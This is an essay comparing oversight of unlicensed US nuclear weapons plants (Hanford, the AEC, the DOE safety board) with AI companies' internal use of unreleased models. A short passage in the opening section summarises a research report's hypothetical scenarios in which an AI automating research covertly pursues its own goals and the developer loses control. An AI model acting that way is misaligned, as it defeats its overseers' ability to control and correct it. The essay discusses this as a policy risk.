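# Overseeing dangerous work that never reaches a market, from weapons laboratories to AI used inside the companies that build it

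## Why some dangerous work needs no licence

Licensing makes it illegal to start or continue an activity without a regulator's permission, which the regulator can refuse or withdraw. Governments use it for nuclear power stations, new medicines and much else that could hurt people who had no say. Equally dangerous work can fall outside licensing when an organisation does it on its own premises and for its own purposes. The United States has made nuclear weapons this way since the 1940s. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now do something comparable when they use a powerful new system internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

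### Two reactors and a language model

In the mid-1980s two large reactors ran on the Hanford Site, a federal reservation in Washington State. The older one made plutonium for nuclear weapons from 1963 to 1987, according to the site's history page, *N Reactor*. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Comparison of DOE's Hanford N-Reactor With the Chernobyl Reactor* (1986) that UNC Nuclear Industries ran the plant under contract with the Department of Energy, and that the local utility bought its steam to generate electricity. The plant needed no licence, even though it was the more powerful of the two reactors, at 4,000 megawatts of heat.

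The newer reactor, WNP-2, generated electricity for the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities, and needed a licence to run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Facility Operating License* (1983) begins with the regulator's findings that the builders had substantially followed their construction permit, that the operator was technically qualified, and that there was "reasonable assurance" the plant would not endanger the public. Even then, the regulator limited the reactor to 5 per cent of full power (166 of 3,323 megawatts of heat) until it gave further approval, and it attached 29 numbered conditions. The operator could not drop an essential start-up test without prior consent, and it had to report within one hour any accident that might release radioactive material above the legal limits.

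On 24 February 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, a published account of its tests and risks, Anthropic first held a 24-hour review because it was worried about damage to its own computer systems. It had never held such a review before. By the date of the card, 7 April, the model had been in use inside the company for six weeks, and Anthropic was releasing it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. No regulator had to approve the February decision, which Anthropic made alone on the basis of its own review.

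Internal AI use, often called internal deployment, means a developer's use of its own AI system inside the company, before release or without one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines it slightly more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Mythos Preview met both definitions until the partners received it.

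### What brings a licence into play

The law treated the two Hanford reactors differently because of whom they were run for, not because of their size or danger. When Congress opened nuclear power to private firms in 1954, it required licences for commercial plants but exempted facilities that contractors build or run "under contract with and for the account of the Commission", as the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* puts it. The Commission was the federal agency that then made the country's nuclear weapons, and its successors kept the exemption.

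Whether a reactor at Hanford needed a licence depended on whom it was run for. WNP-2 needed one even though it belonged to a public body, and N Reactor did not, even though a utility bought its steam. The common description of this as a line between public and private is therefore slightly inaccurate.

In other fields, three events usually trigger licensing: someone sells a product, a private owner takes charge of something dangerous, or the public gains access to it. Each event exposes people to a risk they did not create and may be unable to judge. Each is also easy for a regulator to see; a sale, for example, has a date, a buyer and paperwork. Work inside an organisation may have none of these, and it can grow from a trial into routine use without a clear moment when an outsider would expect a licence application.

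Whether a law covers AI used only inside the company that builds it therefore depends a good deal on the verb the legislature chooses. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They concluded that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of them, and a few definitions expressly include internal use. This finding concerns what the words permit, and it depends on particular readings that a developer's lawyers could contest.

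Hazardous work that needs no licence is usually self-regulated, meaning that the organisation doing the work also sets, checks and enforces its safety rules. The Department of Energy (1995) applied the term to itself, writing that it "self-regulates many aspects of safety" at its nuclear facilities. Self-regulation can include detailed written rules. Anthropic has a long written policy on catastrophic risk, which it describes as voluntary, and one of its own officers makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's assessment of that risk.

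External oversight is scrutiny of safety by a body that the organisation doing the work neither controls nor funds. Even an honest consultant does not qualify if the company pays them. The test is this strict because self-regulation has a built-in conflict of interest, which officials inside the system have acknowledged. GAO reported that a Department of Energy task force listed removing this "inherent" conflict among the benefits of outside regulation.

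### The American nuclear agencies

The weapons complex is the set of government-owned, mostly contractor-run plants and laboratories that make, maintain and dismantle US nuclear weapons. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history of the board that the Library of Congress prepared for the board itself, recounts how management of the complex has changed hands several times.

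- The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, ran the complex until 1975 and was responsible for its safety as well.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's licensing work in January 1975 and has licensed US commercial nuclear plants ever since.
- The Department of Energy (DOE) has held the weapons complex since 1977, after a short-lived agency had looked after it for less than three years.
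- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of DOE, has managed the weapons work since 2000.
- The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, or simply the Board, is the independent advisory body that Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety in the complex.

Self-regulation continued after the Board was created. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Our Mission and History* still calls the Secretary of Energy, whom the Board advises, the "operator and regulator" of the defence nuclear facilities.

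### Three reasons for leaving work exempt

State ownership is the oldest reason. Licensing gives the public some continuing control over dangerous things in private hands, and Offenhauer describes that control as a precondition for allowing private reactors at all. A government that owns a plant already controls it, so a licence appears to add nothing. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) went further in a report to Congress, arguing that refusing the Department of Energy a licence would stop critical national security work and that fining it would only take public money away from safety. The Board also objected that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could overrule the President and Congress.

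The Board had a stake in this, because one plan then under discussion would have abolished it and given its work to the NRC. Its point about fines is sound for a government department but much weaker for the private contractors who run most of the plants, because a contractor would pay a fine out of its own profit. The ownership argument also depends on the assumption that a department with weapons to deliver will weigh safety against output as the public would.

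Secrecy is a separate objection, and it applies to licensing in particular because the process is so public. Neighbours of a planned commercial reactor can ask for a hearing, and courts can review the decision. GAO considered outside regulation of DOE's plants in 1981. In a digest reprinted in *Better Oversight Needed For Safety And Health Activities At DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1982), it judged that an outside regulator would be the surest way to make oversight independent and win public confidence. But it did not recommend one, citing practical concerns such as classified information and access to weapons plants.

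Those concerns are real, but they are mainly reasons to avoid open hearings. They do not rule out inspection by someone with a security clearance. The NRC has licensed some government-owned facilities, including a few operated for the military, though Offenhauer adds that none took part in weapons production.

The last reason is the belief that work kept indoors, especially research, harms nobody outside. The belief makes some sense, because a prototype exists in few copies, trained staff handle it, and a regulator who steps in early may stop an experiment before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. Hanford relied on distance to separate its work from the public. According to GAO's 1986 comparison, no permanent residents lived within five and a half miles of N Reactor, and only 240 lived within ten.

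However, hazardous material can escape the site where it is used. By the time the Board began work in 1989, radioactive and toxic materials had contaminated soil and groundwater across DOE's sites. Some fields have abandoned the assumption that hazards stay inside. Stix and colleagues surveyed industries that handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, and found recurring requirements for risk evaluation and limits on who may use the material inside the organisation.

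AI weakens the assumption in another way, because a model can act through any computer system it can reach. Anthropic's 24-hour review was meant to rule out damage to the company's own infrastructure, but Stix and colleagues describe two ways that AI could cause wider harm without being released. In one, a company automates its AI research with a system that covertly pursues its own goals, and gradually loses control of what it is building. In the other, a company gains so much capability without outsiders noticing that it can disrupt democratic institutions. Both scenarios are hypothetical and involve systems more advanced than those that existed when their report appeared in early 2025.

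A private AI developer cannot cite state ownership as a reason for exemption. It can cite secrecy, but mostly to protect trade secrets and prevent theft of its models, which are weaker grounds than protecting a weapons design. The exemption for internal AI use therefore depends mainly on the idea that nothing leaves the company.

### Four strengths of external oversight

To say that an activity is "under oversight" leaves open how much the overseer can do about it. Four strengths are worth keeping apart:

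1. Disclosure: the organisation must tell outsiders what it is doing, what could go wrong and what safeguards it has. Nobody has to approve the account, and nobody has to act on it.
2. Advice that must be answered: the overseer puts its advice in writing, and the organisation may reject it but may not ignore it. The Board's formal advice to the Secretary of Energy works this way.
3. Enforceable rules with penalties: an outside body can hold the organisation to binding requirements and punish a breach, though the work needs no prior approval.
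4. Permission before work begins: this is licensing, the regime that governed WNP-2.

Requiring an agency to answer the advice it receives makes more difference than it might seem. The AEC had expert safety committees from the 1940s onwards but could disregard them without explanation. Under a duty to reply, a senior official must give a written reason, which Congress and the press may find.

Regulation and licensing are also easy to confuse. The Board's 1998 report defines regulating as controlling or directing an activity with authority to penalise violations, "with or without licensing or permitting authority". A government could therefore impose rules and fines on an organisation without requiring it to apply for a licence. In practice, a strong regulator combines several of these powers. The NRC's licence for WNP-2, for example, granted permission and imposed reporting duties and binding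 rules.

Licensing differs from other forms of oversight because delay hurts the operator. WNP-2 stayed at 5 per cent power until the NRC was satisfied, so the operator had good reason to produce the evidence quickly. Under disclosure, advice or penalties, work continues while the overseer reads, writes letters or prepares a case. The Board saw the power to hold up work as the great fault of licensing, and warned that opponents of nuclear weapons could use hearings and appeals to cripple the weapons programme. That warning is fair, but delay is also how licensing protects against harm, and this protection matters most where the harm would be grave and hard to undo.

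Whatever its formal powers, an overseer needs the right to enter sites, attend meetings, question staff and read documents. Without this access, it can judge only what the organisation chooses to send.

### How AI companies differ from weapons plants

The weapons complex has the longest record of outside scrutiny of exempt work, but AI companies differ from it in at least three ways that affect which lessons can apply to them.

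One difference is ownership. Congress pays for DOE's plants and can question the Secretary about them. It has no such leverage over an AI company, so outsiders generally need a statute or the company's consent to get access. But penalties make more sense for AI companies, because a fine on a private developer costs its shareholders money and takes nothing from a public safety budget.

The hazards differ too. Radiation comes from material in a known place, and instruments can measure it. The NRC could write a limit of 3,323 megawatts into a licence and check whether the operator kept to it. Software can be copied, and what it can do depends partly on the tools and permissions people give it. Anthropic concedes in the Mythos Preview card that its assessments of what its models can do rest increasingly on subjective judgement, because many of the tests with clear scores had become too easy for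 the model. An AI regulator would therefore struggle to set a limit that could be checked as reliably as the NRC's.

AI models also change much faster than nuclear reactors. N Reactor ran for 24 years. WNP-2, now the Columbia Generating Station, received a 40-year licence in 1983, since renewed to 2043 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Columbia Generating Station*). Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview in February 2026. By 25 June it was correcting the system card for two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic 2026), and it has since described a 5.1 version of each. A regulator that spent a year reviewing one model would finish after the company had moved on to another. Licensing the company's safeguards instead of each model would avoid this problem.

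## 1946 to 1979: Weapons plants that wrote and checked their own safety rules

The American weapons complex regulated itself before Congress had passed any law on the subject. The Army ran the wartime bomb project from 1942 and hired private companies to build and operate its plants. According to Offenhauer, the project's leaders shared their scientists' knowledge of nuclear hazards ad hoc and left people on site to apply it as they thought best. Congress kept this arrangement when it created the civilian AEC in 1946. It let the agency set whatever standards it thought "necessary or desirable to protect health", but did not specify how to set them or who should check that they were followed.

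The 1946 law also reserved reactors for the government, so there were no private operators to license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62* calls the result "a virtual government monopoly". Weapons programmes took 70 per cent of the AEC's spending for its first 15 years, and its five commissioners were more often lawyers or managers than scientists.

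### One agency, two kinds of reactor

In 1954 Congress ended the monopoly so that utilities could own nuclear power stations. In the opening findings of *Public Law 703* (1954), it said the government needed to regulate "in permitting the property of the United States to be used by others". Another finding covers the use of nuclear material in general, so Congress did not think the government's own work was harmless, but it placed the licensing requirement on outsiders. The law's definition of a "person" who needs a licence leaves out the Department of Energy and its contractors, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) explains. The armed forces and their contractors are also exempt when the President designates them.

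According to Offenhauer, Congress did not treat regulation of the weapons plants as needing a change in the law, so the exemption looks more like an omission than a judgement about how dangerous the plants were.

The AEC now oversaw both weapons work and commercial nuclear power, and it had a conflict of interest in each. It was responsible for the safety of the weapons production it ran, and it licensed the commercial industry it promoted. At first it treated the two much alike. Its staff reviewed each reactor case by case, without clear standards, and relied on what experts could agree on. Often the same experts advised on both, because both used the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent scientists that the AEC had first assembled in 1947. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of the committee's letters for 1958 has 22 entries, including letters about a private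 power station in Minnesota, a university reactor and several reactors at government laboratories.

The two sides make a useful comparison because they shared an agency, a panel of experts and much of their technology, but only one needed licences.

### What licensing made the AEC do

An agency that can refuse a licence needs to tell applicants what would satisfy it, and at first the AEC could not. In November 1959 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained to the AEC's chairman, in *Proposed Study of the Reactor Hazard and Criteria Problem*, of "the absence of written and agreed upon criteria" for judging reactors. The AEC's licensing division drafted criteria for choosing sites. In *Criteria for Evaluation of Reactor Sites* (1960), the committee told the chairman that the draft might become a useful technical document but should not become a regulation.

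The AEC made its siting criteria a regulation in 1962, emphasizing quantities that an applicant could calculate. Siting was the first subject to go through the agency's formal process for making nuclear safety rules, which included publishing a draft for comment. The pressure for binding rules seems to have come more from the officials who decided on applications than from the scientists who advised them. During the 1960s the AEC also worked on stricter standards for radiation exposure, for the strength of the steel vessels that hold reactor cores, and for emergency cooling.

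In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory work from its operating work and put the regulatory staff under a director of regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners. This happened shortly before reactor orders surged. Offenhauer reports that utilities had ordered only eight small power reactors before 1966 but had 52 on order by November of that year. The AEC hired more regulatory staff to write rules and handle the applications, and these staff were not responsible for producing plutonium.

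Licensing also allowed outside scrutiny. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents. Each reactor's owner had to buy $60 million of private insurance, and the government would add up to $500 million. In return, the same law required public hearings on reactor applications. That year Congress also gave the safeguards committee a legal duty to review every application for a nuclear power plant. Anyone could comment on draft regulations, and, as the reference entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* notes, the courts could review licensing decisions.

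For some years the hearings mostly helped the industry win over local people. By the early 1970s opponents were using them to delay plants and raise their costs. But the hearings made the AEC defend its reasoning to people who wanted it to be wrong, and the weapons plants had no equivalent.

It is harder to establish how much safer all this made commercial plants. Most of the evidence is about rules, staff and procedures, and half the core of a licensed reactor melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. Offenhauer describes a good deal of sloppiness in commercial operations before that accident. Licensing produced a much better system for finding and correcting faults, but it still missed some serious ones.

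### Orders written into contracts

The AEC's weapons staff also wrote safety standards and collected them in a manual. Most were internal orders and directives, which the staff could change without telling the public or asking for comment. The staff then had to write these orders into the contracts of the companies that ran the plants.

This system had weaknesses at each step. The staff were slow to draft the orders, so contractors relied on their own experience for many safety questions. Nobody systematically asked the contractors what they had learned, so their experience did little to improve the standards. Even when a contract contained an order, contractors tended to treat it as a goal to reach over time. The AEC had too few qualified people to inspect the plants. Offenhauer quotes Joseph DiNunno, later a Board member, as saying that the first forceful attempt to bring federal safety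 expectations into weapons production came in 1959. By then the AEC had been running the complex for 12 years.

The AEC could in theory have cancelled a contract over safety, but it depended on its contractors to meet its production targets. When a regulator shuts a utility's reactor, the utility bears most of the cost, whereas the AEC would have been stopping its own work if it had shut a plutonium reactor.

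On paper, the weapons side had something close to licensing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote in one of its safety studies that the AEC required a written hazards report, which the safeguards committee had to approve before anyone started a new reactor or modified an old one. But the AEC had made this rule itself, and no outsider could hold the agency to it.

The AEC also investigated its own accidents. On 3 January 1961, an accident at SL-1, a small reactor at the AEC's testing station in Idaho, killed three people. The AEC's general manager convened a board of investigation the next day, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), which oversaw the agency for Congress. The committee published the board's findings and planned hearings. This gave the investigation some outside scrutiny, but the committee was not very detached, because it championed nuclear power.

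A near miss at Hanford's N Reactor followed the same pattern. General Electric, the reactor's designer, had reasoned in 1964 that one kind of major accident could happen only if three separate control and shutdown systems failed together. If each failed less than once in a hundred years, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be less than 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. This calculation is correct only if the failures are independent, and nobody could test a system for a hundred years to confirm the failure rates.

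On 30 September 1970 a monitor of N Reactor's coolant flow signalled for a shutdown, but the safety rods failed to go in automatically. The backup system then stopped the reactor safely. *Investigation of N Reactor Scram of September 30, 1970* covers the findings and corrective action of two teams, one from the AEC and one from Douglas United Nuclear, the contractor that ran the plant. The teams may have done good work, but neither included anyone from a body that could have kept the reactor shut against the AEC's wishes.

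### Advice the AEC could turn down

In 1948 an expert panel of 12 people surveyed health and safety across the AEC complex and warned that the agency's methods of disposing of radioactive waste, "if continued for decades", would present "the gravest of problems". The panel asked for more research and for clearer responsibility for safety, but the AEC had no duty to act on this advice or even to reply. Four decades later the complex still held millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid in tanks, and congressional hearings had exposed contamination at plants such as Fernald in Ohio.

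The AEC asked about waste again in 1966, this time through a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Idaho National Laboratory's *A Question of Mission* recounts that the committee suggested starting over and putting waste-producing plants in places chosen for their geology. The AEC did not release the report. Senator Frank Church of Idaho eventually obtained a copy and published it in the *Congressional Record*. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, objected that the committee had gone beyond its purpose. He also had some grounds for doubting its work, because its members had visited neither Hanford nor the Idaho station. The AEC should have rebutted the report publicly on these grounds rather than withhold it.

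The best-documented dispute was about containment, meaning a strong, sealed building that would hold in radioactive material if a reactor's core melted. The early Hanford reactors had no containment, which the safeguards committee had accepted in the 1940s because the site was remote and its ventilation had filters. But the AEC wanted more plutonium, and by 1958 General Electric was running the five oldest reactors at 1,350 megawatts of heat, although their builders had designed them for 250.

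In October 1957 a fire destroyed a British plutonium reactor at Windscale. The committee then resisted further power increases at Hanford, and power stayed at its January 1958 level for most of the year. The committee relented in December, after the AEC began seriously considering systems to confine a leak. The committee could therefore influence decisions about the reactors even though it had no formal authority over them. But the reactors did not get full containment, because General Electric thought it too expensive for an accident it considered extremely remote.

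Meanwhile, distance was becoming a weaker safeguard. Local landowners wanted to farm the Wahluke Slope, across the Columbia River from the reactors, and the AEC proposed lifting its restrictions on part of it. In *The Wahluke Slope* (1958), the safeguards committee told the AEC's chairman that better confinement would substantially reduce the danger to people living there.

N Reactor gave the AEC a chance to start again with a new design. *Troubles Plague U.S. Nuclear Plant Akin to Chernobyl*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a secret 1958 report in which the safeguards committee judged that a large escape would be "so catastrophic that adequate containment must be provided". The committee conceded at one point that leaving out containment would cost less. The AEC fitted a filtered confinement system instead, and members of the committee were still asking during the planning whether this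 was adequate. The AEC had rejected the committee's main request but did not entirely ignore the committee, which approved raising the reactor in steps to 75 per cent of full power after it started. N Reactor still had no containment dome in 1986, when three professors criticised its safety before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Critical Safety Issues Overlooked at Nuclear Plant, 3 Professors Charge*.

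Other reactors that the committee reviewed at about the same time fared better:

- At Indian Point in New York, a private company needed a licence for its power station. The committee reviewed the company's proposed containment in December 1958, as it recorded in *Consolidated Edison Reactor* (1959).
- At Savannah River, a weapons site in South Carolina, the AEC planned a test reactor of only 60 megawatts. It was going to have containment, according to the committee's *Heavy Water Components Testing Reactor* (1958).
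- At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the committee asked for either a different site or gas-tight containment for a research reactor. In *High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR)* (1960) it was already considering a new site.

Like N Reactor, the reactors at Savannah River and Oak Ridge were exempt from licensing. An exempt organisation could still take safety advice, and sometimes did, but no one could insist on it when the advice was expensive, as it was for N Reactor.

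### The Navy's strict exception

The Naval Reactors programme designed the reactors that power American submarines and other warships. It too was part of the AEC and worked without an outside licence, yet people throughout the nuclear industry regarded it as the industry's best-run part. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led it from the late 1940s, gave contractors firm direction, insisted on training and on keeping to standards, and had the engineers who designed a system help write its procedures.

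The Navy's programme needed no licence, but some of its practices also spread through the commercial industry by way of licensing. The AEC followed the Navy's example when it turned to written standards for private reactors, and the NRC copied more of the Navy's practices after Three Mile Island.

Several unusual conditions made this possible. A naval reactor has to work reliably at sea with its crew living close to it, so the Navy's need for a useful reactor was largely a need for a safe one. At Hanford, by contrast, running a reactor harder produced more plutonium, and shutting it down for repairs stopped production. Rickover's staff also knew enough to direct their contractors in detail, while the AEC's weapons staff often lacked that knowledge. Rickover was also willing to enforce standards for decades.

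That last condition is a weak basis for copying the programme, because nothing outside the programme would have obliged a laxer successor to keep Rickover's standards. The evidence for its success also comes partly from an insider. Offenhauer bases some of the description on an interview with John Crawford, who had spent ten years in the programme, and reports its methods and reputation rather than accident figures. Still, the naval programme shows that work can be careful without a licence.

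### Did the exemption cause the gap?

Safety reviews at weapons plants and power stations looked similar in the mid-1950s and grew apart as licensing was established for the power stations. The timing suggests that licensing caused the gap, but the weapons plants also differed from power stations in other ways that could explain it.

The plants' age explains the least. Old equipment was causing trouble by the 1980s, but N Reactor lacked containment when it opened, and contractors were treating safety orders as distant goals when many of the plants were still fairly new. Age also matters more when a plant has no licence. A commercial licence expires, and the owner must then make a case for continuing to operate. The Savannah River production reactors had no stated design life, and officials avoided mentioning one.

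Secrecy explains more, because it kept warnings from people who might have acted on them. The safeguards committee put its warning about N Reactor in a secret report, so none of the titles on the list of its 1958 letters mentions the reactor. Workers were not informed either. *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (Harvard Crimson, 1989) covered a Senate staff investigation of 1947 to 1954, which drew on the records of an AEC advisory committee. Senator John Glenn, whose committee released the investigation, said that the weapons programme had exposed large numbers of workers to potentially dangerous risks and "did nothing to warn them". Glenn was campaigning for outside oversight, so his summary is not neutral.

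The naval programme was also secret, yet it was strict. Secrecy is a good explanation for the lack of public hearings, but the AEC could have written its orders promptly and hired more inspectors while keeping the work secret.

The pressure to produce is the strongest rival explanation. It fits the AEC's choices about which advice to take, since the AEC could move a research reactor at Oak Ridge without losing any plutonium. It also explains why the AEC was reluctant to punish contractors. But if it were the whole explanation, safety should have improved a good deal when the pressure eased. By the mid-1960s the country had nearly as much plutonium as it expected to need, and between 1964 and 1971 the AEC closed a number of its older reactors, which removed some of the worst risks. Yet Offenhauer describes the weapons side's safety system as still relatively relaxed in the late 1960s, with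 no great urgency about defining or enforcing standards.

The AEC faced similar pressure on the commercial side because it badly wanted nuclear power to succeed, but there it had to publish rules and defend its decisions at hearings and in court. The most plausible reading is that production pressure did much to create the danger in the weapons complex, and that the exemption from licensing removed outsiders' means of pushing back. The next decades would show that licensing was not the only possible means, but in this period the weapons plants had no real substitute for it.

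### The regulators leave

In 1974 Congress decided that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who led the committee responsible for the bill, complained that it was hard to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins". In weapons production the commission was itself the industry, yet Congress split only the commercial side, leaving the conflict of interest in the weapons complex. The new NRC took the AEC's regulations and regulatory staff. The safeguards committee moved with them and turned almost entirely to commercial reactors, so the weapons complex lost its most experienced outside reviewers.

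The Department of Energy took over the complex in 1977, during an energy crisis that occupied most of its attention. It often copied NRC standards into its internal orders, but it chose which ones to copy and enforced them itself. When others pressed it to obey environmental laws at its weapons sites, it replied that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from those laws as well.

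## 1979 to 1988: Why Congress created an advisory safety board

The reforms that followed the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 applied mostly to commercial reactors. A presidential commission advised letting them keep running if the industry corrected significant faults. The NRC stationed inspectors at every site it licensed and put much more emphasis on training operators. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluated plants and shared lessons among them.

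DOE examined its own reactors too. In 1981 a panel under John Crawford, the veteran of the naval programme, reported that headquarters had not updated its policies to match the NRC's new requirements. DOE also lagged behind the industry in its rules for choosing and training reactor operators, and the panel found only isolated improvements at the reactor sites.

So DOE knew within about two years where it had fallen behind, but it made few changes. A weapons build-up had begun with President Carter's last defence budget and continued under President Reagan. Offenhauer quotes a later employee of the Board, who recalled that busy plants concentrated on weapons parts and "deferred other things", including maintenance.

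### Fernald and the auditors' reports

This problem was especially bad at the Fernald plant in Ohio, which processed uranium for the weapons complex. In the 1970s the government considered closing the plant and stopped investing in it, so its equipment became obsolete. In the early 1980s, DOE raised the plant's production goals. J. Dexter Peach, an assistant comptroller general at GAO, testified in *Environmental, Safety, and Health Aspects of the Department of Energy's Nuclear Defense Complex* (1987) that, according to DOE's own documents, Fernald's management put production ahead of its workers' safety and health.

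Fernald shut down in December 1984, after DOE disclosed that excessive uranium dust had escaped through the ventilation system in a recent three-month period. Senator Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, began an investigation the next year. Offenhauer gives the quantities that came out at the hearings:

- More than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley over three decades.
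- Nobody could document the whereabouts of another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in processing uranium.
- Five million kilograms of radioactive and hazardous substances had gone into pits and swamps, from which they could seep into groundwater.
- About 200,000 canisters and barrels held waste that nobody had precisely identified.

It is troubling that the plant could not account for the missing 337 tons, though they may not have leaked at all. The leaks into the river valley are clearer evidence against letting operators oversee such work themselves, because those leaks reached people who had nothing to do with the plant.

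Glenn had been requesting GAO reports on the weapons complex since July 1980. Offenhauer counts 21 reports between 1979 and 1987, requested by Glenn and others, in which GAO consistently called for more independent safety oversight. In 1981 GAO traced many of DOE's shortcomings to its structure and asked for a separate safety office inside the department. DOE disagreed at first, but created the office in September 1985 after a report for the Secretary of Energy, John Herrington, called the department's environment, safety and health work "a disgrace".

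DOE was much less willing to let outsiders check its work. In June 1986 GAO reviewed the safety analysis reports for eight working facilities. These reports are supposed to show that a plant's design, construction and operation are safe. DOE had never approved some of them, others contained little or no comparison with design criteria, and assumptions about serious accidents varied from report to report. GAO wanted an outside group to review such reports, but DOE replied that another level of oversight "would not provide any additional assurances". Peach found this hard to understand, because DOE did call in outside experts when it was worried about a particular reactor.

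GAO also reported in September 1986 that groundwater was contaminated at eight of the nine sites it had examined, in many cases at levels hundreds or thousands of times the limits for drinking water. At a few sites, the contamination had spread beyond the site boundary.

### Chernobyl and the N Reactor

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union exploded and burned, spreading fallout as far as Italy and Finland. N Reactor at Hanford, which also had a graphite core, was the only American reactor that even superficially resembled it. By then N Reactor had run three years past its expected life, and many of its parts were deteriorating.

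Herrington appointed six experts, known as the Roddis panel, to review it. Two suggested shutting it down, and the other four wanted DOE to improve its safety systems faster. DOE stopped the reactor in January 1987 for a $50 million upgrade, and it never made plutonium again.

Peach (1987) told senators that October, in *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities*, that DOE's internal studies had already identified nearly all of the panel's recommendations. The panel therefore mainly added pressure to act on them, but that pressure was limited because DOE had no duty to follow the advice or explain why it had not. Peach warned that DOE might restart the reactor before it had carried out all the recommendations.

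More alarmingly, the four production reactors at Savannah River ran between 1979 and 1986 at power levels substantially higher than their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident. The contractor reduced power in the autumn of 1986. The National Academy of Sciences, which was reviewing the reactors at Herrington's request, thought the cut was too small, so DOE reduced power again in the spring of 1987.

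The Academy's final report, in October 1987, found that the American reactors were not unstable in the way Chernobyl's had been. But it found major gaps in what DOE knew about how they would behave in a severe accident. It blamed DOE for relying almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, and called the arrangement "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors".

Two political changes helped turn these findings into legislation. The Democrats won the Senate in the 1986 elections, so Glenn became chairman of the Governmental Affairs Committee in January 1987. The arms race was also easing. Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed deep cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty banning a class of missiles. The easing weakened the case for secrecy and for putting production first. GAO had been reporting safety problems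 for years before Chernobyl, so the new evidence probably mattered less than having more people in Congress who were ready to act on it.

### Three bills of different strength

By 1987 most of those involved agreed that there should be some kind of permanent outside body, but they disagreed about its powers. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Safety of DOE nuclear facilities* records two days of hearings that November on three House bills, one of them the counterpart of Glenn's Senate bill.

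H.R. 783 came closest to treating the weapons complex like the commercial nuclear industry, because it would have put the complex under the NRC's jurisdiction. H.R. 2047, from Representative Norman Dicks of Washington State, would have created a new agency under a single administrator. The administrator could have set limits on radioactive emissions and suspended operations or construction after finding that "the health and safety of the public is not reasonably protected".

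Glenn's bill, S. 1085, proposed a board of three nuclear safety experts. The board could investigate, summon witnesses and make recommendations, which Glenn called "advisory, not mandatory", but it could not set standards or order a plant to close.

That description understated the bill. Peach explained what would happen if DOE declined a recommendation that the board considered important for public health or safety. DOE would have had to give one of three reasons, each with its own consequence:

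1. If DOE said that the measure was technically or economically infeasible, the President had to certify to Congress that he supported DOE, or else order it to comply.
2. If DOE lacked the money, the facility had to close unless the President asked Congress for funds.
3. If the President found a "paramount national security interest", he could exempt the facility for up to a year at a time.

Glenn denied that his board could shut anything down. It could not order a closure, but its advice could have led to one if the administration refused to seek the money. The bill therefore gave DOE a strong reason to take the board seriously without giving the board direct control.

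Some environmental campaigners wanted the NRC to do the job, but the NRC did not want it. Its representatives told Congress that the agency lacked the resources, that DOE's reactors differed technically from commercial ones, and that it had never dealt with weapons production. They also valued "the clear distinction between military and civilian uses of atomic energy". In a later letter to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1993) said it had feared that the public would link commercial power stations with nuclear weapons, and that the agency would be drawn into trade-offs between nuclear safety and national defence.

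The practical objections were the weaker ones. Congress could have provided more money and staff, and the NRC had inherited the safeguards committee that once reviewed the Hanford reactors. Glenn wanted to use that committee, and his bill would have let it add up to five members to help the new board. The worry about defence trade-offs is harder to answer, because an NRC that could stop the only source of a weapons material would have been making defence policy without the expertise or mandate to do so.

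### The five elements

Peach gave Congress a test that it could apply to any of these proposals. It had five elements:

1. Independence: the overseer must be structurally separate from DOE, so that DOE cannot influence its funding, its staffing or its choice of what to examine.
2. Technical expertise: the overseer needs knowledgeable staff as well as knowledgeable leaders, and enough of them to do more than cursory reviews. Otherwise it will depend too heavily on DOE's own information.
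3. Power to review: the overseer must be able to examine facilities whenever it needs to, with clear access to sites and records.
4. Authority to require an answer: DOE must have to address the overseer's findings and recommendations. Without this, Peach warned, the overseer could become another consultant, like the Roddis panel.
5. Public findings: the public and Congress should be able to read whatever is not classified, so that problems come out as the overseer finds them.

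Expertise, the power to review and public findings caused little argument. The dispute was over independence and the authority to require an answer.

Hardly anyone objected to letting the President appoint the members, although Herrington would have preferred to appoint them himself. DOE worried that an independent board would be free to choose its own subjects and decide how much safety to demand. Peach thought this freedom was the point of the arrangement. The board could take a strong position on safety without considering production, and DOE would then weigh production in its reply.

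The fourth element was ambiguous. GAO (1987), summarising testimony that Peach gave under the same title in June, referred to authority to "force DOE to comply" with recommendations. By October Peach was asking only that DOE be made to "address" them. The summary may have been loosely worded, but the difference matters because the two sides were arguing over whether DOE should have to comply with recommendations or only answer them.

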